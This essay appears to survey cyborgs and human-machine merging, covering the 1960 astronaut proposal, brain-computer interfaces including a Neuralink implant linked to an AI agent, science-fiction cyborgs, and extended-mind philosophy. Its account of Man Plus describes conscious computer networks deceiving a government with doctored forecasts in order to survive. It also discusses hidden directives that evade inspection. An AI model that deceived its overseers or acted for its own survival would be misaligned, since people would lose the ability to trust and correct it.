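# Merging humans with machines to keep control of them: the argument, the cyborg in philosophy and fiction, and responsibility for joint action

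## What is a cyborg, and what does merging with a machine involve?

A cyborg is a living being whose functioning depends on artificial parts that work with the body as one system. The word is short for "cybernetic organism", and cybernetics is the study of how animals and machines regulate themselves through feedback. A person with a modern pacemaker is a cyborg in this sense, because the device senses the heartbeat and supplies an electrical pulse when the heart misses a beat. Having a payment chip implanted in the hand doesn't make someone a cyborg, because the chip exchanges no signals with the body.

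Merging, a looser term, means joining a person and a machine so closely that they sense, think or act as one system. Its advocates propose very different degrees of closeness, from a steady partnership with an AI program to electrodes in the brain. Some recommend it because they expect machines to surpass unaided humans and think that people who had merged with the machines could stay in charge. The word "cyborg" is older than that argument and comes from a different problem, though the worry about whether machines would serve people or people would serve machines was part of the idea from the start.

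### The astronaut and the rat

In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) asked how people could survive space voyages that might last years or even thousands of years. Manfred Clynes designed physiological instruments at Rockland State Hospital in New York State, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, directed research there. They regarded a sealed cabin full of earthly air as a dangerous stopgap, like a small quantity of water that a fish takes onto land to live in, because "the bubble all too easily bursts."

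Clynes and Kline proposed altering the traveller instead. A fuel cell running in reverse would break down carbon dioxide and return the oxygen, so the astronaut would not need to breathe. A radiation sensor would trigger injections of protective drugs. Clynes and Kline admitted that some of this was bound to resemble science fiction, and *The Cyborg*, a Utrecht University thesis on the origins of the idea, argues that they drew on the science fiction of their day.

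The body keeps its temperature, blood pressure and breathing within safe limits without the person having to think about it, a process biologists call homeostasis. Clynes and Kline's cyborg, which they formally describe as an "exogenously extended organizational complex", is a body with added devices that take part in this regulation, also without conscious thought.

The article includes a photograph of "one of the first Cyborgs", a 220-gram white rat with a capsule under its skin. The capsule was an osmotic pump, invented by S. Rose, that released a drug slowly and continuously with no attention from the animal. Some versions could deliver as little as a hundredth of a millilitre a day for 200 days. The rat is a limited example of a cyborg, since its pump only injects and senses nothing. The fuller design adds a sensor and a controller. In Clynes and Kline's example, the sensor measures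 blood pressure, the controller compares it with a reference value suited to conditions in space, and the difference determines how much of a drug the pump gives. This feedback loop runs by itself, but somebody still has to choose the reference value. Clynes and Kline conceded that their scheme assumed knowledge of the best blood pressure for space, which nobody had.

They argued that an astronaut who must keep checking gauges and making adjustments just to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine". They proposed that automatic devices handle all these "robot-like problems", leaving him free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

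The idea of the cyborg involved delegation from the start. The cyborg astronaut gains freedom by handing part of his own regulation to devices that he does not supervise. This is easy to accept for blood pressure, which nobody controls by deliberate choice anyway. It is harder to accept for a decision that the person would otherwise make, and the 1960 article, the first published account of the cyborg, already contains such a case. An astronaut in the middle of a psychotic episode might deny being ill and refuse medication, so Clynes and Kline proposed that people on earth, or a companion on board, should be able to trigger the dose. For extreme pain, they proposed instead that the astronaut himself should be able to choose unconsciousness.

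### How a brain-computer interface works

Clynes and Kline wanted devices that worked without the person's awareness. Most current talk of merging is about the brain-computer interface (BCI), which usually responds instead to what a person is trying to do. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted in *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) that experts have not agreed on a definition of a BCI. GAO's working definition is an electronic technology that lets a person control an external device with brain signals.

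The disagreement is partly about whether the user must intend to control the device. Under the strict definition from BNCI Horizon 2020, a European research project, the device must measure brain activity directly, give the user feedback, operate in real time, and rely on the user choosing to perform a mental task each time. A broader definition, which Wolpaw also gives in *Brain computer interfaces*, requires only that a system measure activity in the central nervous system and convert it into artificial output that replaces, restores or improves on natural output. Under this definition, a device may respond to brain activity that the person never meant as a command. For example, GAO's earlier *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2022) reports that NASA researchers have used BCIs to identify when a pilot or an air traffic controller is prone to error.

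Casey Harrell, who lost his voice to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement, uses an intentional BCI that turns his attempts to speak into text. The researchers who worked with him describe the system on Springer Nature Communities, a site where scientists write about their papers. Electrodes record activity in his speech motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs the muscles of speech. Software then extracts useful measurements, called features, from the recording, such as how often individual neurons fire. A decoder, the program that translates recorded brain activity into a command, a word or a movement, converts the features into words, and a computer speaks them in a voice that resembles the one he lost. The user sees or hears the output as feedback, and carries on or tries again. Harrell can also use the same electrodes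 to move and click a cursor by attempting to move his hand.

For a cursor, the decoder can be a piece of simple arithmetic. Call the firing rates of the recorded neurons r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The program multiplies each rate by a weight and adds up the results:

horizontal speed = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

A second set of weights gives the vertical speed. Engineers find the weights by asking the person to attempt movements towards known targets, then choosing the weights that best match the recordings to the intended directions. Current decoders are often more elaborate, but their outputs are still statistical guesses about what the person was trying to do, and they still need calibration because each person's brain signals are different. GAO describes a back-and-forth training in which new users also learn to produce signals that the system can recognise. Some developers now add language models,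 which predict what the user means to say from the words so far. This speeds up communication, but part of the sentence then comes from the prediction rather than from the person's brain signals.

The devices described so far read from the brain, meaning they record its signals. Other devices write to it by putting signals in, usually as small electrical currents. Doctors have long treated Parkinson's disease this way, with electrodes that stimulate structures deep in the brain. GAO's 2024 assessment left out stimulating devices but noted that some definitions of a BCI include them. The wider definition is more useful for the question of merging, because a device that writes can change what a person feels or does, whereas one that only reads can misreport what the person wants.

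BCIs also differ in whether they need surgery. Wearable devices, which don't, sit in a cap or headband. Most pick up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG), and some shine near-infrared light through the skull to track blood flow. Bone and skin weaken the signal. Implants measure it at close range, so their users can control devices faster and more precisely, but the operation can lead to infection. Surgeons can push electrodes into the cortex, lay them on its surface, or thread them through a vein in the neck into a blood vessel in the brain.

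None of the surgical routes has a long safety record. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the published studies of all of them and found reports of neurological and wound complications, as well as participants who lost functions they had come to depend on. The groups of patients are small and sometimes overlap, which makes it hard to compare types of implant, and Tu declines to call any of them generally safe. According to GAO, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any implanted BCI for sale as of December 2024, and the risks of brain surgery confined trials to people with severe disabilities. Almost everything known about implants therefore comes from attempts to restore lost abilities. Merging for the sake of control would require augmentation, the use of technology to give a person abilities beyond the usual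 human range, and there is very little evidence about that.

### Degrees of closeness

The connections between a person and a machine can be ordered from loosest to tightest. The loosest is the use of an ordinary tool, such as a keyboard, which a person works with their fingers and can walk away from.

A wearable stays on the body and may take signals from it directly. In April 2021 the FDA authorised the first wearable brain-computer interface for rehabilitation on the American market. The system helps stroke patients regain control of an arm and hand, and it uses a wireless EEG headset that the patient can still take off at the end of a session.

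An implant that reads brain signals is harder to leave behind. In October 2025, surgeons in London gave a man with motor neurone disease an implant made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company. UCLH BRC's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* identifies him only as Paul. The day after the surgery, he moved a computer cursor by thought and went home. The implant carries signals out of his brain, and he gets feedback by looking at the screen.

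Some implants can also send signals into the brain. The German company CorTec implanted electrodes in a man recovering from a stroke, to stimulate his brain and help him regain movement. He then used the same hardware to control a computer. CorTec's chief executive told Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, that to the company's knowledge no single implant had been used for both purposes in one patient before.

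The next step is to connect the implant to an autonomous system, a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. The blood-pressure loop of 1960 is a very small example of such a system, since it sets the dose by itself. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software or other tools. In the autumn of 2026 Neuralink connected an implant to one, as the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). A man with ALS who can no longer speak or move unaided silently says "Hey, Neuralink" and states a task. Grok, an AI model from another of Musk's companies, then takes over the computer's operating system and carries out the task. Neuralink's engineers tested this during a 72-hour session at the man's home, along with a feature that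 detects when he is trying to speak, so he doesn't have to press a button first.

With a cursor, the user makes every click himself, but with Grok attached he makes one decision and the agent makes the many smaller ones that follow. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) also notes that the link is a prototype with a single participant. An earlier Neuralink user, Brad Smith, had a looser arrangement in which Grok suggested replies for him to send. Even then, Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reports, observers wondered which words were his and which were Grok's.

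At the far end of the scale, a computer would take over the work of part of a person's brain, so her mind would run partly on that computer. She might, for example, be able to remember her childhood only while a certain program was running. If the computer failed, she would lose some of her own thinking, whereas Paul would lose the use of a cursor. Nobody has built anything like this, though some of the more ambitious proposals for merging depend on it.

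The steps on the scale measure more than one quantity. Neuralink's link to Grok only reads brain signals, so it is physically less intimate than CorTec's implant, which also stimulates the brain. It comes later on the scale because the machine does more of the acting. A phone is involved in much of its owner's thinking even though it is outside the body, unlike a pacemaker, which sits inside the chest but plays no part in thinking. Because of examples like the phone, some philosophers say that nearly everybody is already a cyborg.

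### Control and the right to the last word

An AI system can fail to serve a person's wish even when a decoder reads it correctly. Suppose the man with ALS silently asks for dinner and every word comes through. Grok might still order a meal he cannot swallow, because the order satisfies the request as he worded it. Researchers use the term alignment for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves want or value. A better implant would help with alignment to the extent that the trouble lies in getting the message across, but a faster connection would not change what the AI system does with a message it has received correctly.

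Human control and human authority are also easily confused. Human control is people's practical power to direct, correct and stop a machine. Human authority is their recognised right to make the final decision. A shop owner who lets a program reorder her stock has authority if her contract with the supplier allows her to cancel any order before the lorry leaves. But if the program places four hundred orders overnight and the lorries leave at six in the morning, she has very little control, because she won't have read the list in time. A cleaner who could unplug the computer at midnight has some control over the program but no authority.

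A contract or a law can give people authority over a machine, but their control over it depends on things such as whether they can see what it is doing, understand it, and step in before it has finished. Merging is supposed to secure control. The man with the link to Grok clearly has authority over his own computer. Once Grok has started on a task, his control depends on whether he can follow the steps as they happen and how quickly a silent "stop" gets through. Chip.pl reports that Neuralink has not yet published detailed figures on the system's speed, its accuracy in recognising commands or its reliability.

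## How has science fiction imagined the merger?

Writers imagined people with machine parts long before Clynes and Kline coined the word "cyborg". Edgar Allan Poe's satire "The Man That Was Used Up" (1839) is about an imposing soldier who turns out to consist almost entirely of artificial parts. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyborgs* sorts the many later examples by the purpose of the machinery. Medical cyborgs have replacements for lost body parts, functional cyborgs are modified for a job, and adaptive cyborgs are redesigned for an alien environment.

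To examine control, it is more useful to sort the stories by who gives the orders after the operation than by what the machinery is for. Cordwainer Smith's Martel and Frederik Pohl's Roger Torraway both undergo surgery to work in space, but Martel ends up managing his own heartbeat by hand, while Torraway doesn't know that computers have steered the project that rebuilt him.

### The machine inside rules the man

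In *The Ablest Man In The World*, a story the New York *Sun* printed anonymously in May 1879, Edward Page Mitchell imagined a machine that replaces a brain. Staff at a German spa mistake Fisher, an American tourist, for a doctor and bring him to Baron Savitch, a brilliant young Russian diplomat who has fallen ill. Fisher finds that the top of the baron's head is a silver dome that unscrews.

The baron's physician, a former watchmaker named Rapperschwyll, later explains what is underneath. By improving on Charles Babbage's mechanical calculators, he had built a machine that drew conclusions from facts, free of the "personal equation" that spoils human reasoning. He then took an eleven-year-old boy from a Moscow asylum, where everyone believed the boy incapable of thought, and replaced his brain with the machine.

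Rapperschwyll argues that this must lead to power. Great men, he says, are only slightly cleverer than the people around them, yet Napoleon's slight advantage was enough for him to overrun Europe. Someone who surpassed Napoleon as Napoleon surpassed his own marshals would therefore rule the world, and Rapperschwyll expects Baron Savitch to do so within ten years. Savitch already has a fortune that gossip puts at forty million rubles, and the Tsar listens to him. Fisher disables Savitch with whiskey, unscrews the dome, tears out the machine and drops it into the Atlantic.

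Savitch is an extreme case of merging, because none of the boy's mind is left for the machine to merge with. The boy's body gives the machine human authority. No government would have let a machine negotiate on its behalf, but the diplomats of Europe accept a handsome baron because they don't know there is a machine in his head. Rapperschwyll calls himself the baron's creator, yet he never appears to give him an order. He keeps the mechanism in repair and waits to see what it will achieve.

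Mitchell also makes Fisher's case weaker than Fisher believes, and leaves open the possibility that Fisher has killed a person. Fisher's evidence against Savitch consists of Rapperschwyll's boasting and Savitch's flirtation with the fiancée of Fisher's best friend. Savitch has been friendly to Fisher for weeks. He groans when Fisher opens his head, and as the machine sinks, Fisher thinks he hears a despairing cry, though it may have been a gull.

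In Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976), the man who becomes a cyborg keeps his brain, and the ruling machines are somewhere else. The American government wants a cyborg who can live on Mars without a spacesuit. *Man Plus by Frederik Pohl* (Virginia, 2019) recounts how the astronaut Roger Torraway, at first fourth in line for the conversion, becomes first after one man dies, another leaves the programme on the president's orders and a third breaks a leg. Surgeons mechanise his heart and muscles, remove his genitals and replace his eyes and ears with a sensory array that fans out like a bat's ears. A passage quoted in Antonio Caronia's *The Cyborg*, a treatise on artificial people (not the Utrecht thesis of the same name), describes sensors under his new skin that measure and record everything happening inside him.

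Torraway's handlers also control him in ordinary ways. He falls in love with his nurse, who is secretly a psychiatrist assigned to report on his state of mind. A reader reviewing the novel at Worlds Without End notes, as a sign of its age, that his systems cannot run without a backpack-sized computer in contact with a mainframe. Once on Mars, he discovers how capable his new body is and frees himself from the people who came with him.

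At the end of *Man Plus*, the narrator, who says "we" throughout, turns out to be the Earth's computer networks, which have become conscious. They want to survive, and a nuclear war would destroy them along with everyone else. According to SFFWorld's *Man Plus by Frederik Pohl*, they fed the government doctored forecasts so that it would pursue the project. Kirkus Reviews (1976), in its original review, revealed only that a "shadowy presence" was monitoring events.

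The computers have already influenced the decision to build Torraway, so they never need to take over his limbs. The president can cancel the project whenever he likes, but his control is much weaker than it looks because he has no independent way of checking the forecasts that persuade him to continue. Pohl makes this harder to judge by letting the deception turn out well. The project brings a period of peace and improves both humanity's and the computers' chances of survival. People and machines want the same outcome for the time being, which helps explain why nobody notices that the computers have been choosing it.

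### The owner rules the cyborg

Paul Verhoeven's film *RoboCop* (1987) is about a cyborg whose official duties conflict with the interests of the company that built him. The corporation OCP runs the Detroit police. When a gang shoots officer Alex Murphy to pieces, OCP uses what remains of him to build a law-enforcement product. Doctors save one of his arms, but the executive in charge tells them to remove it because the plan was for a completely artificial body. A colleague reassures the executive that Murphy signed a release when he joined the force and is legally dead.

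Murphy can read three of the directives in his program: serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law. A fourth is classified. He discovers what it does when he tries to arrest Dick Jones, a senior OCP executive who has been working with the gang. His body seizes up because the directive forbids him to act against the company's senior officers.

Murphy's three public directives are genuine, and he does enforce the law. For most of the film, he behaves just as a cyborg without the hidden rule would. The rule changes his behavior only when the law requires him to arrest one of his owners, so an inspector who watched him deal with ordinary robberies would have no reason to suspect it existed.

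By the end Murphy has recovered some of his memories and uses his own name again, but this doesn't free him from the directive. In the last scene Jones takes OCP's chairman hostage, and Murphy can do nothing until the chairman fires Jones. Jones is then no longer an officer of the company, and Murphy shoots him, but the directive still protects every other executive.

In *Ghost in the Shell*, Masamune Shirow's 1989 manga and Mamoru Oshii's 1995 film, a state owns the cyborg's body. Motoko Kusanagi, a major in a Japanese security unit called Section 9, has an entirely artificial body and a heavily augmented brain. In the film, she says that she and her colleagues can resign if they give the government back their bodies and the memories stored in them. Because she would lose her body by leaving, the government doesn't need to install a hidden directive to control her.

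The film also has a victim who is controlled through false memories rather than through his body. A hacker known as the Puppet Master uses a refuse collector to carry out part of an attack, while the man believes he is privately trying to find out why his wife wants a divorce. The police have to tell him that he has no wife or child, and that the hacker gave him his memories of them. Murphy notices when he can't control his body, but the refuse collector doesn't notice that he is being controlled, because he is doing what he wants to do for reasons the hacker supplied.

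The Puppet Master is a program, built for another branch of the government, that has become conscious and wants to merge with Kusanagi. She accepts. Government snipers destroy her body, and the merged being wakes up in a new one that her colleague Batou bought on the black market. Kusanagi has escaped her employer by joining herself to another machine, and her new body, unlike the old one, does not belong to the state. The film leaves open whether the merged being is still Kusanagi.

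A cyborg's owners can profit from it without commanding it. In D. G. Compton's *The Continuous Katherine Mortenhoe* (1974), a television reporter has cameras implanted in his eyes. He decides where to look, but his employers receive the pictures.

### The group absorbs the person

The first Cybermen, who appeared in the *Doctor Who* serial *The Tenth Planet* in 1966, had no owner. Kit Pedler, a medical scientist who advised the programme, had discussed the idea behind them with his wife, a doctor, in 1963. Surgeons had begun to replace failing organs, and the Pedlers wondered what would happen to someone with so many artificial parts that he could no longer tell whether he was a man or a machine.

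Pedler and his co-writer Gerry Davis turned this into the history of a whole people. The inhabitants of Mondas, a twin of the Earth that has drifted out of the solar system, fear that they will die out, so they replace most of their bodies with machinery, though in the original serial they still have human hands. They find that they cannot stay sane like this, so they remove their emotions. There are too few of them and their number keeps falling, so they convert other people by force. Each step solves a problem, but removing their emotions also removes the feelings that might have made them object to the forced conversions.

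In Doctor Who, the people of Mondas become the Cybermen by merging with their technology. They survive as a species and stay in charge of the technology, and no rebellious machine ever takes control from them. If staying in control means only that the descendants of human beings direct the machines, the Cybermen have succeeded. An advocate of merging who finds them horrifying must want something more, presumably that each person should still be able to refuse.

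*Doctor Who* brought the Cybermen back in 2006 with a different origin. In a parallel London, a dying businessman called John Lumic creates them by putting human brains into robot bodies. They still have steel bodies and no emotions, but they are now a product that a company imposes on everybody else, rather than the result of a whole society going wrong together.

The Borg, who first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989, go further than the Cybermen by joining their members' minds. They capture people, fit them with implants and connect them to a collective with a single mind. New members contribute everything they know and have no separate say in how the collective uses it.

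The 1990 story "The Best of Both Worlds" shows what this means for one man. The Borg capture Jean-Luc Picard, captain of the starship *Enterprise*, and use his knowledge of his own side's defences to destroy a fleet sent to stop them. His crew then recapture him while he is still connected. Data, the ship's android officer, reaches the collective through Picard's implants and instructs the Borg to sleep. This works because the link carries commands in both directions, which also means that an enemy who gains control of one member of such a collective can attack all of it.

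The Borg had no leader at first. The film *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996) gave them a queen, and the Cybermen acquired Controllers with power over the rest. The scriptwriters may only have needed somebody for the hero to argue with. But the change makes the politics more familiar, because one mind directing thousands of bodies is a dictatorship, whereas the original Borg had no ruler to overthrow.

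### The person keeps command and pays for it

*Scanners Live in Vain* (Smith, 1950) describes people who merge with their instruments and continue to run them. Cordwainer Smith was the pen name of Paul Linebarger, who wrote the story in 1945. In the story, an effect called the Great Pain of Space kills anyone who travels through space awake. Surgeons prevent this by cutting the brain's connections to the rest of the body, except those for sight and muscle control. The patient can no longer hear, smell or feel, and a box of instruments in his chest shows him the state of his heart and nerves.

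In the opening scene Martel, a Scanner, stamps across a room in anger and sees a table hit the floor. He looks down to check whether his leg is broken. He can't hear his own voice, which has become so harsh that his wife prefers him to write. He tells her he is "a man who has been killed and kept alive for duty" and asks how he would know if he were dead.

Two kinds of people have this operation. Scanners volunteer for it, and the public honours them. Habermans are mostly criminals sentenced to it. The surgery is the same, but Scanners read and adjust their own instruments, while habermans, as *The Cyborg* points out, have no direct control over theirs. Scanners read the dials for them, put them to sleep when the readings are dangerous, and wake them for work.

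Martel can control his body, but only because he doesn't feel it. A cranching wire restores his senses for short periods. During one of these, the recorded smell of roast lamb reminds him of a burning ship, and his pulse races until the instruments swing towards danger. He reflects that a body is easy to manage from outside, by sight alone, but very hard to manage while living in it.

Martel has to keep checking his own gauges, like the astronaut Clynes and Kline warned about ten years later. Their automatic devices would have freed his attention, but they would also have taken his vital functions out of his control. Smith's Scanners take pride in monitoring their bodies themselves.

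A scientist called Adam Stone finds a way for ordinary people to travel through space awake, so nobody will need Scanners any more. Their leader calls an emergency meeting, where their pride leads them to vote to have Stone killed. Martel, who has come to the meeting with his senses switched on, opposes the plan. His friend Chang, whose senses are off, also opposes it but will not defy the vote. Martel kills another friend to save Stone. Surgeons then restore the Scanners' bodies, and the guild survives as a guild of ordinary pilots.

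People who have given up their bodies for the sake of control have a reason to keep that sacrifice necessary. The Scanners are honest about the dangers of space, but this motive makes them the last people who should decide whether a safer method is allowed.

A critic in the fanzine Speculation argued that in Smith's fiction "the man part remains in command", and that the evil in this story is the loss of emotional reward rather than being part machine. This reading fits Martel well but fits the habermans badly, because someone else commands a haberman's body.

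In Martin Caidin's novel *Cyborg* (1972), a test pilot named Steve Austin loses both legs, an arm and an eye in a crash, and a government agency rebuilds him and employs him as a secret agent. His new limbs are stronger than the old ones, and he controls them. Nobody has altered his mind or given him a hidden directive, and unlike Murphy, he can refuse an assignment. But he could never have paid for the limbs himself, and the agency that paid for them decides what they are for. The title of the television version, *The Six Million Dollar Man* (1973–1978), refers to the cost of rebuilding him. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bionics* credits the series with establishing the popular image of the "bionic man", a term that has partly displaced the older word "cyborg".

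### Comfort under the Minds

In most of these stories, losing control is a disaster. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, describe a rich society spread across the galaxy whose people have largely given up control and live very well. Many of them have a neural lace, a fine mesh that grows through the brain and connects it directly to machines. The lace can also record a person's mind, so a copy can be revived after death.

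Artificial intelligences called Minds, far more capable than any human, run the ships and artificial worlds where the citizens live. People can vote on large questions and are free to leave, but they don't run anything important, and few of them want to. The lace lets them communicate extremely well with the Minds, but it doesn't make them the Minds' equals.

Their safety depends on how the Minds choose to behave. In *Excession* (1996), a ship called *Grey Area* reads people's thoughts without their consent, which it can do from outside whether or not they have a lace. The other Minds find this disgusting and shun the ship, and their disapproval is the main thing that keeps the practice from spreading. No human in the novel could enforce the rule against a Mind that ignored it.

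Banks plainly likes the Culture, and a reader may agree that the arrangement is good for its citizens. But advocates of merging usually recommend a closer connection to machines as the way for people to stay in charge, and in the Culture the machines are in charge even though people have that connection.

### What the stories can and cannot establish

A story can separate things that usually occur together. The habermans and the Scanners have had the same surgery, but the Scanners give the orders, so comparing them distinguishes the effects of the surgery from the effects of rank. Savitch has human authority with no human mind behind it, and the refuse collector acts by his own will but for reasons someone else gave him. These cases don't have to be likely, only coherent, to show that there are different kinds of control. We can then ask anyone who claims that an implanted person is in control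 which kind they mean.

Fiction is also good at showing conflicts of interest, because a plot needs characters who want different things. An engineer's diagram of RoboCop would show a man, a computer and a set of directives, but the film also shows the executive who wanted an exemption from those directives. Tatiana Bazzichelli writes in her preface to *The Cyborg* that Caronia used science fiction in this way, to bring out the power structures in a society.

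Stories provide almost no evidence of what will probably happen. Savitch's machine reasons without error because Mitchell has its maker say so, and Murphy's directive is secret because a public one would have spoiled the scene in Jones's office. A film about an implant that worked for forty years under the care of a conscientious clinic would be dull, so the number of fictional cyborgs who fall under somebody's power reflects what holds an audience more than the risks of surgery. Optimistic stories are equally weak evidence, and the benevolence of Banks's Minds is no reason to expect real machines to be kind.

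Authors can also leave out whatever they don't know. Caronia observes that Smith says little about how anyone makes a Scanner, and suspects that this vagueness is part of the story's charm. A real proposal would succeed or fail on those details. *RoboCop* gives a buyer good reason to ask whether an implant has a mode that only its manufacturer can use, but only someone who has examined the device can answer.

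Fiction and engineering have still borrowed from each other. Clynes and Kline may have owed something to science fiction, and Pohl, according to Caronia, followed their studies quite faithfully in designing Torraway. The influence of the laboratory on fiction is easier to document. The word "cyborg" had reached a comic book, *Space Man*, by 1962, two years after Clynes and Kline published it, and Pedler based the Cybermen on the surgery of the 1960s. It is harder to show that a novel changed what an engineer built, since an engineer can take a name from a book and get the design from somewhere else.

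## What do philosophers mean when they call people cyborgs?

Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, wrote in 1985 that everybody had become a cyborg. Andy Clark, a philosopher of mind, called human beings "natural-born cyborgs" in 2003. Both meant to include people with nothing artificial in their bodies, but their ideas are separate, and a reader can accept one without the other. Haraway offered the cyborg as a political image that she hoped would change how people on the left thought about technology and each other. Clark argued that some thinking happens in notebooks and other tools.

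### Haraway's political cyborg

Haraway wrote *A Manifesto for Cyborgs* (1985) for the readers of *Socialist Review*, and the essay became famous under its later title, *A Cyborg Manifesto* (2016). She calls it an "ironic political myth", and much of it is deliberately outrageous. She knew that the cyborg came from the armed forces and the space programme, and she was not fond of the astronaut who needs nobody. She admits that cyborgs are the illegitimate offspring of militarism and capitalism, but adds that illegitimate offspring are often unfaithful to their origins.

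Haraway thought that three boundaries had broken down by the late twentieth century. The first separated humans from other animals. She argues that language, tool use and social behaviour no longer convincingly set people apart, and that many people no longer feel the need for such a separation. The second separated organisms from machines. Earlier machines did not move or design themselves, and it was paranoid to think otherwise. By 1985 she was less sure: "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert." That description fits an AI agent better than any machine sold at the time. The third boundary, between the physical and the non-physical, had blurred because microelectronic machines are tiny and work by signals, which makes the power they give people hard to see. She gives the cruise missile as an example.

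Haraway welcomed the confusion because she distrusted stories about an original human nature. Marxists looked back to labour that belonged to the worker, psychoanalysts to the infant's unity with its mother, and Christians to Eden. She argues that such stories start from a lost whole and then justify domination, usually of women and of nature. A cyborg has no lost whole to go back to, so nobody can tell it what its original purpose was.

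This mattered to a practical dispute among feminists about what held their movement together. "There is nothing about being 'female' that naturally binds women," Haraway writes, and she proposes alliances that people choose. Her model is the Livermore Action Group, which campaigned against nuclear weapons laboratories and kept witches, engineers, Christians and Leninists in one organisation. She also wanted the left to stop treating technology as evil, since people who do that give up any say in how to build it.

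Donna Haraway writes that a cyborg world could mean a final "grid of control on the planet" or people who are unafraid of their kinship with animals and machines. She thinks anyone who sees only one of these possibilities will be badly misled. Murphy, the cyborg in RoboCop, is an example of the first, because he has a directive in his head that he can't read.

Near the end of her essay, Haraway writes that "the machine is us, our processes, an aspect of our embodiment", and that machines do not dominate or threaten us. Cruise missiles do threaten us, so the passage makes more sense as a demand that people take responsibility for machines instead of fearing them as an alien power. But a person can accept that responsibility and still have no practical way to stop the machine, and Haraway's essay doesn't offer one.

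In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles objected to the belief that a mind is a pattern of information that could exist without its body. The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined a robot surgeon that reads a patient's brain layer by layer and transfers the contents to a computer, where the patient wakes up feeling the same as before. Hayles found this nightmarish and wanted to know how intelligent people had come to find it plausible.

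Hayles traces it to the 1940s, when Claude Shannon defined information by the probabilities of messages, leaving out what the messages mean and what carries them. This was a sensible choice for telephone engineers, who needed to send any message over any wire. She thinks the error came later, when people concluded that a mind, too, did not depend on what carried it. Information always has some physical form, and a human mind took shape in a body that gets tired and will die. She does not object to close connections between people and machines, but she rejects the fantasy that they free anyone from having a body.

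Present implants give Hayles's objection some slight support, since even Casey Harrell's speech decoder depends on his trying to move the muscles used for speech. Her objection does not settle whether a person could survive a transfer like Moravec's.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that things outside the skull can be parts of a person's mind when they play the right role. According to a footnote, the authors are listed in order of how strongly they believe this. Chalmers, listed second, has since expressed doubts.

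They begin with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can imagine the shape turning or press a button to turn it on the screen. They cite figures from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that put a quarter turn at about 300 milliseconds by button, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 in the imagination. Players also press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it is part of their thinking.

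Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player whose neural implant turns shapes as fast as the button does. It seems natural to count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The button does the same job from outside the skull, and we can't assume that the skull matters, because that is the point in dispute. Philosophers call the rule behind this the parity principle: if we would count a process as thinking if it happened in the head, we should count it as thinking wherever it happens.

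Clark and Chalmers make their claim about beliefs as well as processes, though the philosopher Brie Gertler points out that it is harder to accept about beliefs. In their main example for beliefs, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, just as people believe thousands of things they aren't thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he, too, believed the museum was there before he looked it up, and that the belief was partly in the notebook.

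Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. We would then have to mention the notebook in explaining nearly everything Otto does, which they say would be as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. On their view, the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are identical.

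A surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, just as somebody could steal Otto's notebook. Otto has to read his memories, but the Terminator in the film also sees his displayed before his eyes, and we still call them memories. Inga's brain has a faster connection to her memory than Otto has to his notebook, so Clark and Chalmers introduce Lucy, whose memory has only a poor link to the rest of her brain. Lucy is slower than Inga but believes the same things. If this is right, a slow connection alone doesn't prevent a device from being part of somebody's mind, so long as the person can get at the information when she needs it.

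Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case so clear:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant.
- He can get the information out without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They are less sure of the last condition, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. If the conditions are only partly met, they think there may be no definite answer. If all the conditions are met, they conclude that Otto himself, and not just his memory, extends beyond his skin.

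In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) Clark applied this to the whole species. He argued that human brains are unusually good at making tools part of their routines, from pen and paper onwards, and concluded that people were cyborgs long before anyone had an implant. He cares more about how well a tool fits into someone's thinking than about whether it is implanted. The tool also needn't resemble the brain. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes him and Robert Wilson on "hybrid processes" whose inner and outer parts are very different in kind but closely integrated. People do long multiplication on paper, for example, because the page holds the working steady in a way that memory can't.

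### Coupled to a mind, or part of it

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that a thing is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with the thinker. Nerves connect to the muscles they move but are not part of those muscles. If someone carried a rock everywhere, consulted it often and trusted it completely, the rock would still not be part of her memory.

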